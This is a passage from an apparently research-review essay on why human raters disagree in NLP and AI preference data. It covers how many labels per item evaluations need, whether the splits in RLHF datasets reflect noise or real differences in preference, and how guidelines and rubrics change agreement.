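Raters may disagree because the items give too little context, so each person imagines the missing details differently. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this in a second experiment. They took sentences from Wikipedia as premises and made a hypothesis from each by replacing one word with a related one, such as "boating" with "picnicking". Some raters saw only the two words, some the two sentences, and some the whole paragraph around the premise.

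Disagreement rose as raters saw more context. The average variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words alone, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. In the boating example, most people who saw only the words agreed that boating might or might not involve picnicking. When they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group thought it ruled out picnicking, while a smaller group still thought picnicking was possible. The researchers suggest that people share default readings of words alone, but draw on different background knowledge to interpret longer text.

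Longer texts are also more tiring to read, which could increase variance by making people careless. But random errors should widen a single bell curve without creating a second one, and the mixture's advantage over the single curve grew from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences. It barely changed from sentences to paragraphs (0.22), so fatigue may well have caused some of the extra variance at that step. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call the experiment exploratory.

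In a newer experiment, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026, *In the Eye of the Beholder*) had the same five raters judge each of 225 SNLI hypotheses twice, first against a caption and later against the photograph it describes. A photograph can settle many questions that a caption leaves open, such as whether a man is wearing a hat. Yet average entropy was 0.47 with the caption and 0.54 with the photograph, a difference small enough to be chance. Disagreement fell on 63 items and rose on 85. On another 27 items, the raters were unanimous both times but chose a different answer with the photograph.

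Riedler and colleagues also asked raters how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 6. With captions, average confidence was 5.4 on unanimous items and 4.7 on items that split 3–2, so many people held opposing views with some confidence. The experiment is a limited test of whether information reduces disagreement in general, because all the items came from a group originally labeled "neither" and the researchers chose them so that the photograph would often change the answer. With five raters, the measured disagreement on any one item is also a rough estimate. Still, in both experiments, giving people more to look at did not reliably reduce disagreement.

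### Agreement scores in image labeling

Agreement scores do rise with more raters in one recent study. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, 2026) introduces a way to measure agreement when each rater outlines and names the objects in an image. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst tested it on simulated raters, whose labels start from a reference set of outlines and add errors modeled on those real people make when labeling photographs, document pages and chest X-rays. Every simulated rater therefore has the same target answer.

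Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst held the error rate constant and increased the number of raters from 2 to 18. The agreement score rose steeply at first and leveled off after about six to eight raters. They cite a similar result from real labels of cell nuclei in tissue images, where the combined label stopped improving after about six non-specialists per image.

This seems to conflict with the earlier point that Krippendorff's alpha, which KαLOS uses, averages over pairs of raters and so shouldn't rise as more raters join. The likely reason is that KαLOS must first match outlines of the same object from different raters, a step ordinary alpha doesn't need. It counts an object that one rater marked and another missed as a disagreement. In a separate test, the matching was much worse with three noisy raters than with one, and partly recovered with five. The additional raters probably help KαLOS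 match outlines correctly, without making any two raters' outlines more alike.

The score fell when the simulated raters followed different conventions. It was highest when all but one rater shared a convention, such as five against one, and clearly lower for groups split three against three, three against two or two against two. This is because fewer pairs of raters agree on a convention in a divided group. In a 5–1 group, ten of the 15 possible pairs share one, but in a 3–3 group only six do. Both groups have six raters, so collecting more labels from the same two camps would not fix the problem. Six to eight raters may be plenty for an object with a definite outline, but preference items often have no such reference answer, and the divided groups are a closer match for them.

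### How many labels reveal a split?

How many labels a developer needs to notice disagreement on one item depends on the size of the minority and how often raters make mistakes. Suppose careful raters make mistakes 8% of the time, roughly as in ChaosNLI, and a developer calls an item contested only if it has more dissenting labels than mistakes would plausibly produce. If the developer accepts about a 4% chance of a false alarm, an item needs at least three dissenting labels out of ten, or at least eight out of 50. Ten labels would then reveal a 40% minority 83% of the time but a 20% minority only 32% of the time. With 50 labels, the chance of detecting the 20% minority rises to 81%.

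Comparing two models is a different problem, because the comparison draws on many items at once. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a fixed number of labels between more items (N) and more labels per item (K) when comparing models.

No existing dataset has enough labels to test every combination of total budget and labels per item (K), so the team built a simulator. For each simulated item, it draws a split of opinion, such as 90% "toxic" and 10% "not toxic", from a distribution fitted to real data, then generates K human labels from that split. Model A's K answers come from the same split, so it imitates the rater pool perfectly. Model B's K answers come from a blend of the split and random noise, so it is worse by design. The researchers scored both models against the human labels. They counted a budget as sufficient if two equally good models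 would produce a score gap as large as the one observed no more than 5% of the time. They ran each combination 1,000 times, with total budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels and K from 1 to 500.

They fitted the simulator to five sets of labels. Toxicity has 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 raters. DICES has 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety. In D3code, 4,309 people from 21 countries judged whether 4,554 texts were offensive. The other two sets are answers to separate questions about 2,000 tweets on jobs, with five raters per tweet. One question has five possible answers and the other has 12.

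The best K depended mainly on the metric, the rule for scoring a model against the raters. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's most common answer matches the raters' most common answer. Total variation adds up the gaps between the model's and the raters' shares for every possible answer. The table shows the smallest budget that could separate the two models when 30% of model B's blend was noise, and the K that worked best at that budget.

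| Dataset | Accuracy: total labels | Accuracy: best K | Total variation: total labels | Total variation: best K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Jobs, 5 answers | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Jobs, 12 answers | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

Accuracy usually favors a small K. Suppose 90% of people would call a comment toxic. Model A calls it toxic 90% of the time, and model B does so 78% of the time if the noise is an even coin flip. With one human label and one answer from each model, A matches the human 82% of the time and B matches 72% of the time, a gap that becomes obvious over enough comments. With 100 labels and 100 answers from each model, the most common answer is "toxic" for the raters and both models, so the models tie. The majority vote hides B's errors just as it hides a minority of raters.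 For accuracy, it is therefore usually better to spend the budget on more comments with one label each.

The tweets with 12 possible answers are an exception. No answer dominates there, so one label is probably a poor guide to the most popular answer.

Total variation needs many labels per item because small samples differ by chance. With ten human labels and ten answers from model A on the same comment, the two shares of "toxic" would differ by 10 points on average, even though A imitates the raters perfectly. That is almost as large as the 12-point difference between model B and the raters. With a hundred of each, chance accounts for only about 3 points, so B's error is easier to see. Adding more items doesn't help, because total variation counts chance differences in either direction as error, so they don't cancel out.

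Pandita and colleagues conclude that, with the right metric, a test can take account of disagreement on every dataset with 1,000 labels or fewer, and that the best number of raters per item (K) at that budget was almost always above 10. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, two of the researchers, Korn and Welty (2026), give practitioners the same advice and say that the usual one to five raters per item is often too few. The advice is sound for metrics that compare whole splits, but the best K was 10 or lower in seven of the study's 20 combinations of metric and dataset, including four of the five for accuracy.

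The large values of K also mean very small test sets. For the Toxicity data, 1,000 labels at 120 per item cover about eight comments. For the tweets with 12 answers, 250 labels at 240 per item cover one. Such small sets are enough in the simulation because the noise affects model B in much the same way on every item. A real model might handle insults well and sarcasm badly, and eight comments could easily miss the difference. These values of K are evidence that tests of this kind benefit from many labels per item, but they are less useful as a plan for building one.

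The best K also changes with the statistical method. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval around the gap in total variation, instead of the strongest evidence that a gap existed, the best K was between 1 and 8 on all five datasets. They have not yet checked the simulator's recommendations against newly collected labels, which would be expensive. Telling the raters apart from a model with less noise than model B would take a larger budget.

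In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) used a similar simulator for numerical ratings, such as toxicity on a five-point scale, and arrived at much larger budgets. They found that five to ten ratings per item were not enough for many common metrics, and that going up to 100 could make a test more sensitive without increasing the total budget. When they scored models by how far their ratings were from the human average, a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in total, which few test sets have. The difference from the 1,000 labels in *Forest vs Tree* is partly due to different kinds of ratings and different simulated errors, so neither number is a general rule.

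The metric mattered here too. When the researchers counted the items on which one model came closer to the human average than the other, extra items helped more than extra raters, because a slightly better estimate of that average rarely changes which model is closer.

### When the same raters label many items

Both simulators treat every label as if it came from a new person. In practice, most raters label many items, and a rater who finds everything offensive will push up the score of every comment they see. If the same five people label 1,000 comments, having them label another 1,000 won't average out their habits. A test that ignores this will seem more reliable than it is.

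In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They built thousands of artificial test sets by resampling from datasets that record which person gave each label. In one version, they drew labels for each item separately, which breaks the link between a person's answers. In the other, they drew raters and kept all of each rater's answers together. The DICES data suit this well because every rater judged every conversation.

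Keeping each person's answers together made the tests weaker. For DICES, the best K rose from 40 to 100 at a budget of 1,000 labels, using a metric that compares the model's split with the raters' split. The Toxicity raters had worked in groups that each labeled the same 20 comments. Preserving these groups raised the best K for the same metric from 9 to 20 and the necessary budget from 500 to 1,000 labels.

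The best K did not rise for every metric. For accuracy on the Toxicity data, it stayed at 1, but the necessary budget rose from 500 to 2,500 labels. In DICES, several metrics already did best at 100 labels per item, the highest number tested, so the true best value could be higher. Still, raters' habits raised the necessary budget or weakened the evidence in most of these comparisons. This matters for preference data, where a few dozen contractors often produce most of the labels. If the same 40 people label every comparison, a developer can't treat their 40,000 labels as independent opinions.

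### Does training data need as many labels?

These budget studies are about evaluation sets, which measure a model against human judgments, so their evidence for large K should not be assumed to hold for training. In training, a model can combine single labels from many similar items. Homan and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Christopher Lin, Mausam and Daniel Weld, who argued that developers should usually label more training items once instead of labeling fewer items several times. According to Pandita and colleagues, the custom of collecting three to five labels comes from research on training, and the field later applied it to evaluation without checking that it suited that purpose.

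In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained a language model on 2,179 ChaosNLI items and tested it on 467 others. One version learned from only the majority label for each item, and another learned from soft labels, which keep the full split of the 100 votes. Kohli then repeated the soft-label training with random samples of 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50 labels per item.

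About ten labels per item gave 87–95% of the improvement that 100 labels gave in how well the model matched the raters' splits. Teaching the model which items people disagree about took more labels. Kohli measured this by correlating the model's uncertainty on each item with the spread of the human labels. The correlation was 0.49 after training on majority labels and 0.64 with all 100 votes, and it leveled off at about 20 to 50 labels per item. A cheaper method, which makes the model slightly less certain about every item, did no better than majority labels on this measure because it contains no information about which items are contested.

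The model's accuracy at predicting the majority label was 76.9% with majority labels and 77.8% with soft labels, a difference that could be chance. A developer who only wants the most popular answer would gain little from keeping the split, at least on this task. Kohli kept the number of items fixed, so the experiment can't show whether ten labels on each of 2,179 items are better than one label on each of 21,790. ChaosNLI contains an unusually large share of contested items, so repeated labels might help less with a typical training set.

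For preference data, the evidence is consistent with using single labels for most of the training set, to cover a wide range of prompts at low cost, and collecting 20 or more labels on a smaller random sample. The repeated labels would show how often raters split, and the developer could use them to check whether the trained model is uncertain about the same items. Collecting three to five labels on every item would cost several times as much as single labels and would still miss many cases where 20% of raters disagree with the majority.

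## How much of the disagreement in preference data is noise?

When twenty raters split 12 to 8 on an item, their labels don't show whether the eight would defend their choice or whether some of them would choose differently tomorrow. Two groups of researchers have reached nearly opposite conclusions about how much of this disagreement is noise. Zhang and colleagues examined pairs on which raters disagreed and concluded that most of the disagreement reflects differences in what people like. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels express no settled preference.

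### Ten causes of diverging preferences

MultiPref's raters picked the better answer or called a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2's raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, so Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless all the labels were ties or slight preferences.

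By this count, preferences diverged on 39% of about 10,000 MultiPref pairs and 24% of about 12,000 HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other. The original HelpSteer2 release had left out the roughly 2,000 pairs with high disagreement, and the researchers put them back.

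To find the causes of disagreement, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset to check that they applied the categories the same way. A pair can have several causes, so each column below adds up to about 160%.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A long or a short answer about gold and silver necklaces | 38% | 44% |
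| Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | Two readings of "pretend you are a database server" | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of the poem "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | A wrong method for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |
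| Safety | Rejecting or answering a question about physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Model's abilities | Declining or attempting a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways to challenge a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Format is also a more common cause in both than errors in the answers, such as invented facts. Unclear prompts are more common than errors in MultiPref but slightly less common in HelpSteer2. A rater who overlooks an error has made a mistake, but a rater who notices it and considers it minor has not.

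Much of this disagreement is about taste, such as whether to use a numbered list or headings, rather than moral or political values. The categories closest to values, those about safety and refusals, account for a fair share of MultiPref's disagreements and almost none of HelpSteer2's, probably because MultiPref includes some prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. Even in these categories, a choice between two refusals can depend on tone. A developer can handle disagreement about length by letting users ask for shorter answers, but it can't leave users to decide whether a dangerous question should be answered.

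The table is weaker evidence against noise than it looks. None of its ten categories covers careless choices, and two answers to the same prompt nearly always differ in length or format, so a researcher looking for a reason for a disagreement will usually find one. If four people click at random on a pair with one long and one short answer and split 2–2, the pair will look like a disagreement about length. A stricter test would also check how often raters agree on pairs with the same difference in length. If raters disagree no more often when the lengths differ a lot, length is probably not the cause.

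The three researchers agreed fairly well about causes, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. That shows they noticed the same features, but not that those features influenced the raters. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) asked raters to explain their natural language inference (NLI) labels, then sorted the explanations into causes that linguists had earlier assigned to the same kind of data. The linguists' and raters' causes matched poorly, with an alpha of 0.30. In about 13% of cases, raters gave the same label but understood the text differently. A researcher who reads only the items and labels could easily miss both problems.

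### Labels without a settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues start from older research on surveys. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people answered the same political questions so differently at different times that they seemed to have no opinion. Later, psychologists found that people often form a preference while answering, based on whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently after reading about a 90% survival rate than after reading about a 10% death rate.

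On this basis, the researchers sort labels into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to click something. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot and might form differently next time. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or confusion about it. A genuine preference reflects the person's values or tastes, though it may be weak.

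One proposal is to test raters' consistency in four ways. A developer can show a rater the same item again later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the two answers, or check whether the rater takes a similar position on other items about the same value. Under this proposal, changing one's mind about an identical item suggests a non-attitude, reacting to the wording suggests a constructed preference, and reacting to the order suggests that the rater is not taking much care. None of these tests detects people who apply different standards consistently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, both can pass every test and still disagree.

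The researchers first applied the approach to PRISM, in which people gave chatbot answers scores up to 100. They found 683 cases in which one person had scored answers to two nearly identical prompts. In 136 of them, or 20%, the scores were at least 15 points apart. But only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical answers; the answers in the other 71 differed and may well have deserved different scores. In a wider count of about 44,000 pairs in the paper's appendix, 55% were inconsistent, but the researchers also selected those pairs by the similarity of their prompts.

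The most convincing cases are the 44 in which the prompt, answer and model were the same. One person saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

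The 57% is a share of cases that Ghafouri and colleagues selected for their inconsistent scores, so, as they acknowledge, it can't be used to estimate how many labels overall are non-attitudes. The 44 cases may also come from only a few people, since a person who scores the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 produces three inconsistent pairs.

The classification also depends heavily on what the conversation was about. The researchers called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of any reasonable preference that would explain it. That category included all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, seven of the eight factual cases, and none of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or creative tasks. This is good evidence that people score greetings erratically, but much weaker evidence for the paper's larger concern about judgments of value, because only four of the 44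 cases involved contested values.

A rater's scores can change even when their choices don't. Someone who gives an answer 87 one day and 54 another may be scoring more harshly the second time, and might still prefer that answer to the alternative on both days. Most preference data record the choice, so a change in score doesn't show that the label would change.

### Do inconsistent raters judge harm differently?

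In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful it would be to answer them. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts and 673 cases where the same person scored both prompts in a pair. In 240 of those cases (36%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart.

In four of the seven pairs, however, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other, so a careful rater should score them differently. For example, one prompt about cruelty to a cat asks for much more graphic detail than the other. In each of the remaining three pairs, the prompts make the same request in different words. On those, 71% of the scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

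The wording of the reactor prompts changed the group's average score, which was 80 for the version that mentions "ignoring alarms" and 65 for the other. When a phrase pushes many people's scores in the same direction, adding raters makes the average more precise but doesn't remove the phrase's effect.

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency affects overall harm scores. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected among the same number of that person's scores picked at random. A low ratio means that someone scores the prompts in a theme similarly. The half of raters with lower ratios gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistency isn't random noise that cancels out, because less consistent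 raters tend to be more permissive.

But this measure compares scores for different prompts, so it doesn't test whether a rater would give the same prompt the same score again. Two people might each score five prompts about self-harm, some of which ask how to prevent it. One considers the whole subject dangerous and gives every prompt about 95, while the other gives the prevention questions 10 and the dangerous requests 90. The second person will look less consistent and have a lower average, even if both would give the same scores next week. Some of the permissive raters may be making finer distinctions rather than scoring inconsistently.

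The paper's most quoted result is that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five people from the full pool, and compared them with panels drawn only from the more consistent half or only from the less consistent half. Using the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using the less consistent half reversed it on 11. Some reversals are unavoidable when opinion is close to evenly divided, whichever half a developer removes. The difference of six prompts is a better guide to the specific effect of removing inconsistent raters, and it is much smaller than the headline result.

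Filtering out the less consistent raters could therefore remove a point of view along with the noise. If those raters sincerely think that fewer prompts are harmful, excluding them makes the data stricter and their view less visible. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics, education and several psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so the filter would probably not single out a demographic group. They leave open whether filtering or down-weighting these raters would produce a better reward model.

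### Why more raters can't separate noise from disagreement

Two rater pools can split 60/40 on an item for different reasons. In the first, 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B. In the second, nobody has a firm view, and each person has a 60% chance of choosing A every time they see the item. If a developer collects one label per person, both pools produce the same distribution of results, whether 5 people label the item or 5,000. Adding more people helps the developer estimate the 60% more precisely, but it doesn't show which pool they have.

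Asking raters the same question twice would show how much of their disagreement is noise. If everyone in one pool repeats their choice, the disagreement in that pool comes from consistent differences between raters. If raters in another pool contradict themselves 48% of the time, as often as two different raters contradict each other, the disagreement there is noise.

Real pools probably lie somewhere in between. Let q be the probability that a particular person chooses A on a given occasion, and let p be the average of q across the pool. Then:

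disagreement between two people = 2p(1−p)

disagreement between one person's two answers = average of 2q(1−q)

The first number minus the second equals twice the variance of q, which measures how much people's stable leanings differ. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of disagreement that comes from momentary variation. The table also includes a third pool, in which 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, but each person picks the answer they don't prefer 10% of the time.

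| Pool | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with themselves | Share from momentary variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a firm preference | 0.48 | 0 | 0% |
| Nobody has a firm preference | 0.48 | 0.48 | 100% |
| Firm preferences, 10% slips | 0.49 | 0.18 | 37% |

Some of this variation reflects weak preferences rather than noise in the strict sense. Someone who would choose A three times out of four weakly prefers A, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that a developer can reasonably train on that preference. Stable differences don't always come from taste or values, since people can also misread the instructions the same way every time.

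Even when raters label each item only once, their labels give some information about noise if each rater labels many items. A rater who picks the shorter answer on 45 pairs out of 50 is clearly not choosing at random. The statistical model in *NUTMEG* (2025) uses such patterns to distinguish groups that consistently label differently from people who label carelessly. But this works only for leanings that recur across items. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of annotation in content moderation, found that much of the variation may come from how individuals react to particular items, more than from raters' characteristics or the items alone. With one label per person per item, we can't tell a lasting reaction to that item from a passing lapse.

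### Asking the same person twice

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that widely used preference datasets seldom include repeat judgments of the same output by the same person. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer in each pair drew on stored personal information. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

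They preferred the same answer both times on 51 of the 75 pairs, or 68%. The figure was 74% for the 46 pairs where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% for the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". We would expect this difference if people waver more on close calls, but with so few pairs it could be chance. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer, so the share of reversals could be lower than 32%.

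Even so, instability on this scale could account for a lot of disagreement. Suppose everyone has a firm preference but departs from it 20% of the time. A person asked twice would give the same answer 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Four people who all preferred the same answer would still split on 59% of pairs (1 − 0.8⁴ − 0.2⁴). If they departed from their preference 8% of the time, roughly the rate among the screened raters in ChaosNLI, they would split on 28%. MultiPref's divergence rate of 39% lies between those figures. The comparison is rough, because MultiPref allows ties and Zhang and colleagues left out splits between slight preferences. But it shows that a rate of 39% is compatible with a great deal of noise, even when a researcher can name a plausible cause for every split.

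Raters are more consistent at some tasks than at others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two responses were, and their ratings were highly stable when they later saw some pairs again in reverse order. Judging similarity may be easier than deciding which answer is better, so developers have to measure consistency on their own data rather than assume a rate from another task.

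After its repeat test, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested its model only on pairs where raters had called one option "much better". This removes many unstable labels, but also people's weak preferences. A developer who does the same will get cleaner data that makes raters' preferences look stronger than they were.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each adds $250 to the original cost of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person, which is enough to catch someone who clicks at random but not to rank careful raters. If a person would repeat 80% of their choices, an estimate of that rate from 20 items has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Pooling 500 repeats from the whole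 dataset reduces the error to about 2 points, so it is easier to learn how noisy the data are than which raters are responsible.

### Asking raters for their reasons

If a rater makes the same choice twice, the choice is stable, but the rater may have made the same mistake both times. Asking raters for their reasons can reveal that they misread something or interpreted the task in an unusual way, though people can also give reasons for choices they didn't make.

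Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between AI answers and then explain their choices. On four trials per person, the explanation page secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants reported nothing wrong on 91% of the 200 swapped trials, and 39 of the 50 reported none of their four swaps. Some participants praised details that appeared only in the answer they had rejected. Nine people who had reported nothing during the task described the switch in a questionnaire afterwards, so some may have noticed more than they said.

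Wu takes this as evidence that people construct their preferences during the task. But the page showed only one answer, so participants had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. Someone can prefer A with both answers in view and then, moments later, fail to recognise B as the one they rejected. Some participants who reported nothing wrong even gave explanations that matched their original choice. The experiment more firmly supports the narrower conclusion that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of a firm preference. That is a good reason to have raters check their explanations later.

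Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, built such a check into a dataset of 500 NLI items. They took the items from ChaosNLI, so earlier raters had already disagreed about them. Four people gave each item one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label, producing 1,933 label-reason pairs. At least a month later, the same four read all the pairs, including their own, without names attached and judged whether each reason made sense for its label.

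In one item, the premise is that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that it can cost as much as $5. One person called this a contradiction because the text says "5 or 6 cents, not $5". That person later reread this reason and rejected it, presumably because a low price doesn't rule out a high one, although two of the other three people accepted it. The remaining label was "neither", since the premise gives no maximum.

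Annotators upheld 89% of their own pairs of label and reason. The pairs they rejected were spread across 188 of the 500 items (38%). Removing these pairs raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only the pairs that at least two of the other three annotators accepted raised it to 0.69 instead. The average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50 after annotators checked their own reasons, and to 1.28 after the others checked them.

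Some of the original disagreement was therefore error by the raters' own standards, and some remained after filtering. The second filter needs more caution than the first because it removes reasons that a majority of colleagues reject. This can catch mistakes missed by the rater who wrote them, but it can also discard a minority reading, and both raise the agreement score. The self-check isn't purely a test of error either, because raters saw everyone else's reasons while judging their own, and a better argument may have changed some minds.

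The method would need changes for preference data. NLI raters can check whether a conclusion follows from a text, and may realise that it doesn't. But if someone prefers an answer "because it is short", that reason will nearly always still make sense a month later. Checking reasons would be most useful when an answer contains a factual error or the prompt is unclear. For matters of taste, a developer would learn more by asking raters to choose again.

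### Separating the sources of variation

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a statistical framework that treats a label as a measurement with several sources of variation. The label that person i gives item j on occasion t depends on:

μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i and σ_ijt

Here μ_j is the view of the item that people share, and δ_ij is the lasting difference between that view and person i's own. In the necklace example, a person who always wants the short answer to that question has a δ that favors it. The item's difficulty is β_j, and ρ_i is a general habit of the person, such as being strict. The last term, σ_ijt, varies between occasions, for instance because the person is tired. If δ is small, people are aiming at one answer rather than different ones, so a combined label makes sense.

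The researchers applied the framework to the VariErr data in three ways, two of which show that the apparent source of errors depended on how they defined an error. When they counted a label as wrong if it departed from the consensus, errors varied most between items. The standard deviations, on the log-odds scale, were 0.74 for items, 0.30 for people and 0.22 for occasions. When they instead counted a label as wrong if its own author later rejected it, nearly all the measured variation was between people, with standard deviations of 1.19 for people and 0.05 for items.

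In their third analysis, Chew and colleagues tested whether certain people tended to accept each other's reasons. Acceptance varied most between judges (standard deviation 1.08), slightly less between items (0.97), and least between particular pairings of author and judge (0.48). They conclude that the disagreement mainly reflects systematic differences between people rather than random errors around one right answer.

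The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. Items varied almost as much as judges did, and a large difference between judges can mean that some are stricter, not that they read the text differently. The variation between particular pairs of people is closer to a difference in interpretation, but this effect was smaller. Two people may also agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training, as Chew and colleagues point out. Above all, there were only four raters, far too few to estimate how much people in general differ.

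The same data also can't fully separate δ from σ. In the analysis of labels that people later rejected, each person had reviewed each of their own labels only once, so the model couldn't separate a lasting change of interpretation from a lapse on either occasion. Chew and colleagues warn that the components become confused with each other when a study has few raters or few repeats. They recommend using more raters and having all of them judge the same items more than once.

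A developer could apply that design to preference data at moderate cost. Thirty people could judge the same 100 pairs twice, at least a week apart, with the answers in reverse order the second time. That takes 6,000 labels, the same number needed to label 1,500 pairs four times each. It would cover far fewer prompts but show which splits persist when the same people judge again. The developer could then ask raters to explain their choices on the pairs where the split persisted, to find out whether the two sides want different things or have understood the prompt differently.

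## What does reduce disagreement, if more raters do not?

If two groups of raters read a prompt differently, clearer instructions may help them agree. If they want different things, instructions can still make their labels match, but only by telling one group to set its view aside. A developer can also reword the question, let raters talk to each other, or hire different people. Unlike adding people from the same pool, any of these can make two raters agree more often. But higher agreement doesn't show whether the raters resolved their disagreement or the developer kept it out of the data.

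### Giving raters a rule

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive labeling, in which raters report their own view, from prescriptive labeling, in which they apply a view that someone else has written down. A researcher studying how people differ over hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a social media company training a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues complain that most datasets fit neither kind, because their instructions leave room for personal judgment but aren't designed to record it.

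Sixty people, randomly divided into three groups of 20, all labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Instructions | Two raters agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Control | Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech, given a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Prescriptive | Same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

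(Kappa here is Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters. It is low in the first two groups because about four labels in five were the same answer, so raters would often have matched by luck.)

Because the assignment was random, the three groups probably held similar opinions. The guidelines changed what people reported, but there is no reason to think they changed their beliefs. Mentioning criteria isn't enough to reduce disagreement, since members of the control group disagreed with each other about as much as the people who gave their personal views, and on much the same posts.

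Adding a rule to the guidelines can settle some disagreements without overruling anyone's values. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) sorts the causes of disagreement in NLI data into ten categories, three of which are gaps in the guidelines. In one item, the premise is "Where is art?" and the hypothesis is "What is the place of virtue?" Of 100 raters, 59 called the pair neutral and 40 called it a contradiction. Questions are neither true nor false, and the instructions didn't say how to label them. A sentence explaining how to do so could end this disagreement.

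A rule about hate speech is different because it determines whose idea of hatefulness the model will learn. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that writing such a rule can disregard minority views, but they also see an advantage in people being able to read the guidelines and object to them. A majority vote gives people less to object to, since nobody has to write down the view that won.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters also record which guideline they applied to each item. This would help a developer diagnose the disagreements that remain. If two raters cite the same guideline and still disagree, probably either the guideline is unclear or one of them misapplied it. If they cite different ones, the developer may need to say which takes priority.

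### Rubrics for comparing answers

In preference labeling, the rule is often a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced raters compared answers on 100 items, once with rubrics written by people and once with rubrics generated by Google's Gemini. They matched the benchmark's reference labels 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% with the generated ones.

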